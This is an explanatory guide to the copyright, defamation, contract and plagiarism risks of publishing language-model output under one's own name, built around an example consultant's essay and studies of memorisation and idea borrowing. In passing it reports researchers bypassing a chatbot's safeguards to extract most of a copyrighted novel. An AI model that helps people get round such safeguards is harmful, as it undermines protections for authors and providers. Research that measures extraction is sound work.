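# Legal and intellectual property risks of publishing language-model output as your own

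## Who can own text from a language model, and who can be sued over it

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in answer to a request, called the prompt. The text or code it returns is the output. Many people now publish output under their own names, as articles, reports, software or whole books. The user (the person who prompts the model and reuses its output) then faces two legal questions: whether anyone owns the text, and whether somebody can sue over it. The answers come from copyright, defamation and contract law. A user can be sued even over text that nobody owns, because it can still infringe somebody else's copyright.

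Suppose a project-planning consultant asks a chatbot for an essay on why large projects run late, changes a few words, publishes it under her own name in a trade magazine, and sells a version to a client. The essay opens by comparing time to a river. One paragraph matches, almost word for word, an article by a journalist she has never read. Another paraphrases a scheduling method from a professor's book without naming the professor. A third blames a real, named executive for a fraud that never happened. Few essays would have all these faults, but each raises a different legal problem.

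### How a model produces text

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a May 2025 report from the U.S. Copyright Office, uses a line from Dickens to explain how a language model generates text. After "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", a reader can guess that the next word is "foolishness". Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The system then picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because of this randomness, the same prompt rarely produces exactly the same essay twice.

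The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a huge amount of text, compare its prediction at each point with the word that actually follows, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that the right word becomes slightly more likely. They want the model to learn general patterns of language, but nothing in the procedure limits it to those, and sometimes it learns a pattern so specific that it amounts to the training text itself. Storing passages in a way that lets the model reproduce them is called memorisation. The Copyright Office cites a test on Meta's Llama 3 model using Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each word after that more than 90%.

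AI companies call memorisation rare and unintended, while publishers point to numerous near-verbatim outputs. Memorisation seems more likely with larger models and with texts that appear many times in the training data. A chatbot can also copy an article that its model never memorised, because many chatbots search the web while answering and add the pages they find to the prompt. Providers, the companies that run the models and set their terms of service, filter for copied text, but the Copyright Office notes that no such safeguard is infallible.

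Users who ask for similar things also tend to get similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per request from each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers exceeded 0.8. Different models also gave overlapping answers. When the researchers asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models of the Qwen family both returned "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

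Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, doubt that the scores prove that much. Two answers to one request share a topic and a format, which raises their score, and 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but nobody had collected human answers to the same requests for comparison. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) partly fills that gap by citing work by Wenger and Kenett, in which models' answers to standard creativity tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. It attributes the similarity to shared designs, training objectives and fine-tuning.

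The consultant's river metaphor is unsurprising. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of them compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, and changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. OpenAI warns customers in its *Terms of Use* (2026) that other users may receive similar output. A rival could therefore publish an essay much like the consultant's without having seen hers.

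### What copyright protects

Under section 102(a) of *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, copyright covers "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". The leading case on the word "original" is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991), in which a publisher had taken listings from a local telephone company's directory without permission. There was no doubt about the copying, since 1,309 listings were identical, including four fictitious ones that the company had planted to catch copiers. The telephone company still lost because names and numbers are facts, which have no author.

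The Court held that originality requires the author to create the work independently and the work to have at least a slight degree of creativity. The work does not have to be new. If two poets who know nothing of each other write identical poems, both poems are original and each poet has a copyright.

Like the two poets, the consultant and her rival did not copy each other if both prompted a model and got similar essays, and similarity without copying is not infringement. This defense is much weaker against the journalist, whose article may well have been in the model's training data. In that case the match is no coincidence, even if the consultant never read the article. A Munich court took this view of song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. DW reports that the judges found coincidence implausible because the lyrics were so long and complex.

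Copyright requires authorship as well as originality. The Library of Congress's *Inside the Copyright Office's Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) gives the Office's position that copyright can protect output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, and that supplying prompts is not enough. On that view, which rests on a line of cases about human authorship, almost all of the consultant's essay has no copyright owner. She might be able to claim the few words she changed, if those changes are creative.

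Copyright also doesn't protect ideas, only their expression, meaning the particular words or form that carry them. Section 102(b) excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the author describes it. The distinction dates back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baker v. Selden*, from its 1879 term. Charles Selden had copyrighted a book in 1859 that explained a system of bookkeeping. Baker made account books for much the same system, with the page arranged differently, and Selden's side sued. The Court held that copyright in a book gives no exclusive right to the system the book explains. If a method is common property, any author may explain it or use it in their own way. A monopoly on the method itself would have to come from patent law. Copyright likewise doesn't protect the professor's scheduling method.

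Copyright does not protect style either. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, print a ChatGPT passage that any reader of Cormac McCarthy would recognise as an imitation, though it appears nowhere in *The Road*. Such a passage does not normally infringe, because US courts test for substantial similarity, meaning whether one work takes enough protected expression from another. Liang and Lu consider this test ill-suited to AI and propose treating an output as infringing if the model could not have produced it without the earlier work in its training data. Their rule would make some currently lawful imitations of style infringing. Critics of such extensions argue that they would give individual authors control over broad areas of creative work.

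### Who could bring a claim

The journalist, or whoever now holds the copyright in the article, could sue the consultant for infringement. The claim requires a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work, which might include a paragraph of its sentences but would not include its facts.

The executive's claim is for defamation, roughly a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. A sentence can be defamatory even if it is entirely new, so it doesn't matter who wrote the words first. OpenAI warns in its terms that output may not accurately reflect real people, and it requires users to check output before sharing it.

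The magazine and the client have contracts with the consultant. If she gave them a warranty (a contractual promise that something is true) that the essay was her own original work, either could claim that she broke it. She may also have agreed to an indemnity, a promise to cover their legal costs and losses if the journalist or the executive sues them. OpenAI also has a contract with her. Its terms forbid users to represent output as human-generated when it was not, and OpenAI may close the account of a user who does.

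In the remaining dispute, a competitor copies the consultant's essay onto its own website, and she wants it taken down. OpenAI's terms assign her all its "right, title, and interest, if any" in the output, but if the law recognises no copyright in the text, OpenAI has none to pass on. She could then object only to the copying of parts she wrote herself.

Lawsuits over training concern the copies that AI companies make when they collect text and build a model, while a claim against a user concerns what the user's text contains.

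### The user or the provider

The journalist might prefer to sue the company behind the chatbot, which has more money, but that may be difficult in the United States. According to the National Law Review, courts dealing with automated systems have looked for "some element of volition or causation" rather than conscious copying. Under that test, the person who typed the prompt may be the direct infringer, even without meaning to copy anything. Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* describes a ruling in favour of Quizlet, a study-aid company, in which the court regarded the AI as the user's tool and the user as the one who acted. Perplexity, an AI search company, has made the same argument in its defence, according to Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*. The question is not settled. Pager, a law professor at Michigan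 State University, treats both the user and the AI system as possible infringers, with the user's liability depending mostly on the prompt and the intent behind it.

A provider can also be liable for helping someone else infringe, but the Supreme Court narrowed this liability in March 2026 in a case about the internet company Cox. Under the test in Justice Thomas's opinion, which MLex quotes, a provider is liable for its users' copying only if it intended its service to be used for that copying. A rights holder can show this intent only by proving that the provider encouraged the copying or tailored the service to it. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) concludes that knowing about users' misuse is not enough.

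Courts abroad have been more willing to hold the provider responsible. In the Munich lyrics case, brought by the German music-rights society GEMA, OpenAI argued that whoever wrote the prompt was responsible. The court answered, "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this" (Euronews, 2025). This was a first-instance ruling, open to appeal. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that, under the ruling, control could shift to a user who provoked the output, though simple prompts like those in the case did not shift it. In China, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a provider liable in 2024 for output that infringed the copyright in the superhero Ultraman (*Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, Issues in Science and Technology).

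None of this protects the consultant much, because these rulings concern the machine's production of the text, and she went on to publish it. Copyright includes the exclusive rights to reproduce, distribute and publicly display a work, and she did at least some of those things herself. A court could hold the provider responsible for the output and her responsible for the magazine article. If she loses, she can't expect much from OpenAI, whose terms put the use of output at her "sole risk" and cap its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees, as far as local law allows.

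### Plagiarism is not infringement

The professor has perhaps the best reason to feel wronged and the weakest legal case. Plagiarism means presenting another person's words or ideas as one's own. Universities, journals and newsrooms forbid it, and the penalties can end a career, but it is not in itself a legal wrong. The consultant took the professor's method but did not copy the wording. *Feist* confirms that anyone may restate the ideas in a work, even if its author was the first to propose them.

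Infringement can also occur without plagiarism. If the consultant had printed the journalist's paragraph under the journalist's name, she would not have passed it off as her own. She would still have copied protected expression without permission, because naming the author would not have given her a licence to use it.

Failing to credit a source is also a legal problem when a contract or licence requires credit. A publisher's contract may require proper attribution, so leaving out the source's name would breach it. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text provided they name the source. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that reproduces Wikipedia's text without attribution violates this licence. A user who pastes that text into an essay without knowing where it came from has the same problem.

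## Checking whether the output copies protected work

The journalist would have to prove two things against the consultant, ownership and copying. Ownership is rarely the harder one, although a newspaper usually owns what its staff write, in which case the newspaper would have to sue. Copying is usually harder to prove because courts ask both whether the text came from the earlier work or only resembles it by chance, and whether it took enough protected expression to infringe. A defendant who loses on both points can still argue that the use was fair.

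### Where the words came from

Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts infer it from access and resemblance. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, describes access as a reasonable opportunity to view the original, which anybody has if the work is online. A plaintiff who can't plausibly explain how the copying happened can lose early. Law360's *Taylor Swift Sends Poet's $25M IP Suit To The Dismissed Dept* reports that a federal judge in Florida dismissed a poet's suit against Taylor Swift partly for that reason. The judge also found that the poetry consisted of generic ideas and metaphors, which copyright doesn't protect, so a common metaphor in a model's output, such as a river, probably doesn't infringe.

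The journalist's account is more plausible. The article was online, models train on web text, and the paragraphs match almost word for word. The consultant might reply that both paragraphs come from a third text, such as a press release that the journalist had pasted in. If she can prove it, the claim fails, because the journalist doesn't own text that someone else wrote. Whoever wrote the press release might then object.

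Someone who publishes infringing output can't escape liability by saying she didn't know it was copied. Copyright owners in the United States don't have to prove that an infringer meant to copy, or was even careless. The best-known example is *Bright Tunes Music v. Harrisongs Music* (1976), about George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". The song used two short musical phrases, repeated in much the same pattern, from "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons. The judge accepted that Harrison had not copied on purpose, but concluded that he had copied the tune subconsciously and held that this was still infringement.

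Harrison's case differs somewhat from the consultant's. Harrison had access to "He's So Fine" himself, because it had been a hit in Britain as well as the United States. The consultant never read the article, but the model had processed it, so the question is whether the model's access counts as hers.

There is a good argument that access through a model counts as access to the original. A magazine that prints a plagiarised story infringes even if its editors never saw the original, because the words were still copied from it. A consultant who publishes a paragraph that a model memorised is in roughly the same position as the editors. Courts have also been willing to consider claims that rest on indirect access. Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) describes a novelist's suit over the *Crave* series of novels. The novelist's former agent also represented *Crave*'s author, and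 had sent a version of the novelist's unpublished manuscript to that author's publisher. Nothing in the record showed that *Crave*'s author had seen the drafts, but the court assumed access for the purposes of the motion and considered only whether the books were substantially similar. Because the court did not decide whether there was access, the case is weak authority for access through a model.

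A suit by a group of authors against OpenAI in New York comes closer. Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY* explains that the authors alleged OpenAI had access to their books and ChatGPT's outputs were based on them. The court found this enough to plead actual copying. But OpenAI had trained the model itself, while the consultant had only typed a prompt.

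Her best counter-argument is that she didn't cause the copying, since nothing in her request for an essay about late projects called for that paragraph. This might work against a claim about the text appearing on her screen, but it is much less likely to work against a claim about the article she chose to publish. A careful user should assume that the model's access counts.

### How much copying is too much

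Even proven copying doesn't infringe copyright if it takes only unprotected material. US courts first filter out facts, ideas and stock elements, then compare what is left. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum from thin to thick protection, depending on how much original expression remains. A news article that mostly conveys facts gets thin protection, which covers verbatim or nearly verbatim copying but not a fresh description of the same events. A novel with well-developed characters gets thick protection, so even a heavily reworded version may infringe if it keeps the characters and plot structure.

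The journalist's paragraph therefore has only thin copyright protection, but the consultant's version is still close enough to infringe. If the model had reported the same facts in new sentences, the consultant would have faced little copyright risk.

A retelling of a novel may infringe copyright even if all its sentences are new. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their copyrights. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two summaries of books by George R.R. Martin. He found that a reasonable jury could consider the summaries substantially similar to the novels. He did not find that they infringed, and according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward* he left fair use undecided. Still, publishing a chatbot's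 detailed retelling of a novel carries a legal risk that a search for matching sentences would not reveal.

In the Hachette cover case, by contrast, a judge dismissed the artist's claims. Robert Santora, a freelance artist, had made covers for ten novels by Sandra Brown, according to Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026). In June 2025, Weld's *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations* (2025) reported that Santora had sued the publisher, alleging that it had used AI to derive new covers from his artwork. Hachette had commissioned the originals, so its access to them was hardly in doubt, but the federal judge in New York ruled in July 2026 that Santora had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers. The headline of Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* suggests that he may be able to try again.

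Such a claim is difficult to make about romance covers, because so much of each cover is convention. Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* lists dramatic lighting, striking couples, flowing fabrics and bold typography. After a court filters those out, not much may remain to compare. The case is still useful to AI users, because the defendant was a company accused of using AI rather than one that sells it. A plaintiff who suspects that someone fed a work into an AI system won't win if the result isn't similar enough to that work.

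No fixed number of words is safe to copy. A copied phrase may be de minimis, meaning too small to matter legally, but the popular rules about changing a tenth of the text or staying under 300 words have no basis in the statute. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation* for printing about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir. Those words were a very small part of the book, but the Court ruled as it did partly because they were the heart of it.

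*The Nation* had argued fair use, which depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. The consultant has an argument on two of them, because the article is factual and she took one paragraph. But she used it commercially and for the same purpose as the journalist, to explain something to readers. She would have a much stronger case if she had quoted the paragraph to criticise it, but she can't claim to have been criticising an article she didn't know about.

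Some courts have held that training a model on books can be fair use, as in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), which Haviv and colleagues discuss. That ruling does not protect a user who publishes a passage the model produced.

### How often ordinary prompts return existing text

Most studies of memorisation try to force a model to reveal its training data, which the consultant didn't do. Aerni and colleagues instead tested ordinary requests in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024). They asked popular chatbots for everyday writing, such as letters and tutorials, and measured what share of each response lay in runs of at least 50 characters that also appeared verbatim in a very large collection of web text.

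For some kinds of request, the share of model output that overlapped with online text reached 15%. Text that people had written for the same tasks overlapped far less. Some responses were much worse than average, including ones that the researchers could find online in their entirety. Prompts that discouraged copying lowered the average overlap but did not eliminate these extreme cases.

Fifty characters is only eight or ten words, so many of the matches were probably stock phrases, such as the closing line of a job application. The share of text that infringes copyright is therefore probably much lower than the fifteen percent that overlaps. The extreme cases could still infringe even though the chatbots weren't writing novels, because a tutorial can have a copyright owner too. The models are also two years old, and later ones may copy less or more.

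Current figures for ordinary prompts are harder to find because newer work has mostly tested deliberate attempts to extract text. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues gave commercial chatbots the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned about 96%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, and GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4%. These results show that a model can store whole books, but the consultant can infer little from them about whether an essay on late projects copies protected work.

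He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, also chose difficult material, using snippets from 16 in-copyright novels that models have probably memorised. They consider generic prompts low-risk, while the opening of a famous novel may trigger a memorised passage. Their method runs two models side by side, one trained on all kinds of text and the other only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step it blends the models' probabilities, and a budget limits how far the blend may stray from the safer model. If the prompt looks memorised, the budget starts lower. The best settings closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models while keeping the text nearly as fluent. But the method needs access to the models' probabilities, so it is mostly a tool for providers.

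### Memorisation and infringement are different questions

Haviv and colleagues argue that people read too much into memorisation experiments. They consider memorisation relevant to copying, but neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement.

Memorisation alone doesn't show that the output copies protected work, because a model may memorise text that nobody owns, or text that never reaches a reader. Tests for memorisation also give the model a lot of help. Researchers who extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* used passages from the same book as prompts. Haviv and colleagues compare this with an expert reconstructing a deleted file from a hard drive, using special tools and some knowledge of what the file contained. The information is there in some sense, but they doubt that the drive still holds a copy.

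Output can also infringe copyright without memorisation. A model can produce a story that takes a novelist's characters and plot without repeating a single sentence, and thick copyright protection would cover those elements. Haviv and colleagues would therefore judge the risk by how much protected expression the output contains.

Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom they cite, take the opposite view of the model itself. They say that if someone can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of a work from a model, the model has memorised that part and may legally be a copy. This dispute matters only indirectly to most users. It matters more to people who download a model to run on their own machines, because if the model is a copy of the works inside it, downloading it may also copy those works.

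Users should welcome the argument about output with caution. Haviv and colleagues stress the user's role in starting the process, choosing a specific prompt and supplying information. The more a court accepts this, the more easily a provider can blame the user.

### The Munich lyrics case

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the output their prompts produced. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) explains why the Munich Regional Court rejected this argument. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, without using web search. For some tests, they had set up custom versions of the chatbot and described them as experts who knew all lyrics, but the court still regarded the prompts as simple. It reasoned that OpenAI controlled the output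 because it had chosen the training data, designed the models and caused the memorisation.

Mistakes in the output did not help OpenAI's defence. For the children's song "Es schneit", ChatGPT gave the chorus word for word with different punctuation, and made up the verses. The court held that the song was still recognisable. If a suspicious passage contains errors, the rest of it may still be copied.

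No user was a party to the case. German law allows private copying only by natural persons and for non-commercial purposes, which wouldn't cover the consultant's article. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that GEMA has also made clear that it wants licence fees when users make outputs available to the public.

OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v OpenAI*. The appeal was still pending when the German music site laut.de published *KI-Urteil* at the end of July 2026. MLex expects it to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction (*OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*). The regional court has since ruled largely for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno, though that ruling isn't final either. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright*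 (2026) reports that the court again found infringement in the outputs as well as in the training, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. Haviv and colleagues instead contrast models with MP3 files, because ordinary software can reliably play an MP3 file and no such software exists for what a model has memorised.

### Rewritten code and the clean room

Programmers have long used a procedure called a clean room to reproduce what a program does without copying its code. One team studies the original and writes down what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from that description. The second team's isolation is evidence that it didn't copy.

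In March 2026 a dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters, raised the question of whether a model can be the second team in a clean-room rewrite. Dan Blanchard, the maintainer, used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite the library and released the result under the permissive MIT licence. Earlier versions had used the LGPL, which requires modified versions of the code to stay under the same terms. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Pilgrim argued that the rewrite was not clean-room work because Blanchard had worked with the old code for years.

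Blanchard conceded the familiarity with the old code but argued that the new version was independent of it. Claude had started from an empty repository with instructions not to use LGPL code, and a comparison tool found that no file in the new version was more than about 1.3% similar to any file in an earlier one.

Under the US test, Pilgrim has the stronger argument on access, because Blanchard knew the code and Claude had very likely trained on it. But Pilgrim would also have to prove similarity, and the similarity figure, if it is right, makes that hard. Tools that produce such figures compare the structure of code, and could miss a copied table of data or an overall design that a court considers protectable. The two sides argued on the project's public issue tracker, where nobody could give a binding answer. For anyone who rewrites code this way, a careful comparison of the new code with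 the original is safer to rely on than a claim that the model worked in isolation.

### The blameless user

Cohen uses the idea of a clean room to propose who deserves protection. The test is whether the consultant would still have been likely to reproduce the paragraph if the provider had removed the journalist's article, and everything derived from it, before training the model. If she only asked for an essay on late projects, she almost certainly would not have, so she is blameless. If she pasted in the paragraph and told the model to repeat it, a model trained without the article would have given her the same text, so the copying is her fault.

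Cohen turns this into a mathematical guarantee. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user who would copy with probability at most β in the imaginary clean room copies with probability at most κ in the real world. Users could choose the risk κ they can tolerate, then behave carefully enough to keep β low.

An earlier proposal, near access-freeness, compares a model with a safe model that never saw the protected work. It requires that, for any one prompt, the real model be at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe one to produce something substantially similar to the work. With k = 10 the limit is about a thousand times, so if the safe model's chance is one in a billion, the real model's is at most about one in a million. Cohen proves that this limit isn't enough to prevent copying. A user can recover protected text a little at a time over many prompts, and in some models a single prompt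 that contains only a work's unprotected ideas can reproduce the whole work verbatim. Anchored Decoding relies on a similar guarantee, so its good test results don't rule out copying.

Cohen shows that a provider could achieve the clean-room guarantee with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single document can affect the model. The data must also meet a strict condition on duplicates, which covers derivative works as well as exact copies, so somebody would have to work out which texts derive from which. Cohen accepts that collecting enough such data for a large general-purpose model is unrealistic, though it might work in narrower settings.

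Cohen acknowledges that blameless users may be strictly liable under present law. The proposal starts from the view that this is sometimes unjust, because users have no general way to tell whether a particular output infringes. That seems right about the consultant, who could not have recognised an article she had never read, but it would not be much of a defence in court today.

### Suing users after *Cox*

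The Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox* may make copyright owners more likely to sue users, because a journalist whose articles were copied can no longer hold a chatbot company liable just by proving that it knew its users were publishing the copies.

*Cox* doesn't prevent copyright owners from accusing the company of copying directly, as authors suing OpenAI have done. Copyright owners can also sue the user. Copying is much easier to find and prove in a published article with the consultant's name on it than in a conversation on a company's servers. Providers may also feel less pressure to filter their outputs if knowledge alone doesn't make them liable, which would leave users with more copied text to catch.

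Copyright owners may sue individual users even though most have little money and lawsuits are expensive. Record companies sued thousands of people for sharing music online in the 2000s. Of the few who went to trial, Jammie Thomas-Rasset ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs and Joel Tenenbaum $675,000 for 30.

### What two copied books could cost

Those sums were possible because US law allows statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving loss. Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act sets a range for each work infringed, and the court or jury picks a figure within it. If the consultant publishes a longer report that copies passages from two books, each with its own registered copyright, the range applies separately to each book.

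| Finding | One book | Two books |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent infringement, lowest award | $200 | $400 |
| Ordinary infringement | $750 to $30,000 | $1,500 to $60,000 |
| Wilful infringement, highest award | $150,000 | $300,000 |

These limits don't depend on how many copies she sells. If she and her publisher are jointly liable, they owe one award per book between them. The court can add the owner's legal fees, which may well exceed the damages in a small case.

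The owners can claim these sums only if they registered in time, which generally means before the infringement began or within three months of the book's publication. Otherwise they have to prove their actual losses or the consultant's profits, which may be close to nothing if only a paragraph or two was copied.

To get the lower rate for innocent infringers, the consultant would have to prove that she didn't know she was infringing and had no reason to think so. Even then, the court may refuse to reduce the award. The law also disregards this plea if the defendant had access to published copies that carried a copyright notice, as most books do. If she saw the text only through a model, whether that rule applies depends on whether using the model counts as access to those copies. A finding of access would help the owners prove copying and also weaken her claim to the lower rate.

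Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, puts the payment at about $3,100 per title, roughly four times the statutory minimum. The settlement covered Anthropic's own copying, so it is at best a rough guide to what a user might pay. Some providers offer business customers an indemnity against copyright claims, but a user should read its conditions before relying on it.

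### Checks, and what they miss

The easiest check is to search the web for distinctive sentences from the output, in quotation marks. This takes a few minutes and would probably have found the journalist's article. It won't find text behind a paywall, most of the text of recent books, or a sentence in which the model changed two words. A book search such as Google Books can find some of the text that a web search misses.

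Plagiarism checkers, such as iThenticate and Copyscape, compare the whole text with a large collection of works and can often find copied passages that have been slightly changed. Their scores are easy to misread because a high score may come from stock phrases and old quotations that nobody owns, and a long report can score low even if it contains a copied paragraph. A checker can't find a work that isn't in its collection, and it is unlikely to detect a novelist's plot retold in new sentences. AI detectors don't help because they estimate whether a machine wrote the text, not whether the text was copied.

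Asking the chatbot where a passage came from is also unreliable, because a model keeps no list of the documents behind each sentence and may invent a source. If it searched the web while answering, however, the pages it links to are the first place to look for copied wording. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace tool finds exact matches between a model's output and its training data, but only for the institute's own open models.

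For code, GitHub Copilot has a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code on GitHub, and licence scanners look for known open-source files and fragments. Both can miss short fragments, private code and code the model has reorganised.

Prompts are worth checking as well. A request that names a particular book, or pastes in part of it, makes copying more likely and makes it harder to blame the provider. Keeping a record of prompts and drafts can help a user show that she never asked for anyone's work, but it will hurt her case if she did.

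If a check finds a match, the safe course is to delete the passage and write a new one from the facts, or to get permission. If the consultant only swaps words until the checker no longer flags the passage, it could still be substantially similar to the source, and her drafts would show that she knew where it came from. That knowledge can make the infringement wilful rather than innocent.

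## Checking where the ideas came from and whom to credit

Suppose the consultant replaces the journalist's paragraph with one she wrote herself, and the plagiarism checker finds no more matches. The essay still contains the professor's scheduling method without crediting the professor. Copyright doesn't protect the method, but some other rules cover ideas, and one of them might apply even if the consultant has never heard of the professor.

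### How a model passes on an idea without its wording

During training, a model learns which steps tend to go together as well as which words do. If someone asks it how to schedule a large project, it can give the steps of a professor's method in their original order but word each one differently, because there are many likely ways to phrase them. It may also omit the professor's name, since people who use a method often don't mention who invented it. A chatbot that searches the web can do the same with a page it has just found.

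Plagiarism checkers mostly look for shared wording. Suppose the professor's book says "work backwards from the delivery date and give each task a buffer", and the essay says "start at the deadline and leave slack around every step". The sentences share only the words "the" and "and", so a checker would pass the essay, though any project manager would see that the advice is the same.

### How often AI-written proposals borrow

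Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts on language technology to look for borrowed ideas in 50 research documents written by AI. Ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates research. Four were sample proposals from a study by Si and colleagues, in which reviewers had rated a model's proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi generated the other 36 with Si and colleagues' code and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They told their experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source, whereas the reviewers in the earlier study had scored novelty without suspecting plagiarism.

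The experts scored each of the 50 documents from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the whole method matched one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant that a significant part came from two or three. They gave 18 documents a 4 or a 5. The researchers then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24% of all the documents. The researchers could not reach the authors in the other six cases.

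Five of the 12 were among the 14 documents that earlier researchers had published to show what their systems could do. One of these five, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper part by part. For example, the proposal's "resonance graph" corresponded to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix".

The 24% could be too high or too low. People told to find plagiarism may see too much of it, and in four cases the earlier authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. Those authors may also be quick to recognise their own ideas in other people's work. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources, so Gupta and Pruthi consider their figure a lower bound. A bigger problem is that the experts did not search human-written proposals in the same way, so nobody can tell from this study whether models borrow more than doctoral students do.

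Later work suggests that these systems' ideas can look newer than they are. Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested The AI Scientist in 2025 and found that its novelty check classified well-known techniques as new. In a follow-up the same year, Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out proposals written by people or by a model. Once reviewers could read the finished papers, scores for the model's ideas fell further than scores for the human ones, including on novelty. Neither team measured plagiarism. All these studies used models from around 2024, and newer models have solved problems that no human had solved, so they can't have copied those solutions whole.

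### Finding the source

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could catch this kind of borrowing. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, because Claude refused to. They then measured how often each model detected the plagiarism.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar, a database of papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
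| The proposal and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 disguised proposals that the researchers gave them. The models did well when they were given both texts, so the hard part is finding the original. The test can't show how often a model would wrongly flag original work, because every proposal in it was plagiarised.

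A user should therefore spend most of her effort on finding possible sources. She can search for a plain description of the method, leaving out the names the model gave it. She can also ask a chatbot which established methods it resembles, then read the sources herself. Asking the model to add citations as it writes is less useful, because when Gupta and Pruthi tried this, the models mostly cited a few well-known papers. A specialist is still the best check, and the professor's colleagues would probably recognise the method at once.

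Some sources are nearly impossible to find. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1939. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond his use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Borisov, Gabber and Vasiu had been working on a long paper about the conjecture. In a statement quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), the third author says that an unfinished draft went online in January 2025 without that author's knowledge and, as the author understands it, later became "a feed of the AI models".

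None of this shows that the counterexample used anything from the draft. But to rule out the draft as a source, an ordinary user would have had to know about one file on an institute's website. Comparison is easier once someone knows of a possible source. A graduate student asked an AI how a short AI-written paper on the conjecture related to the draft, and received a 37-page reply.

### When using an idea breaks the law

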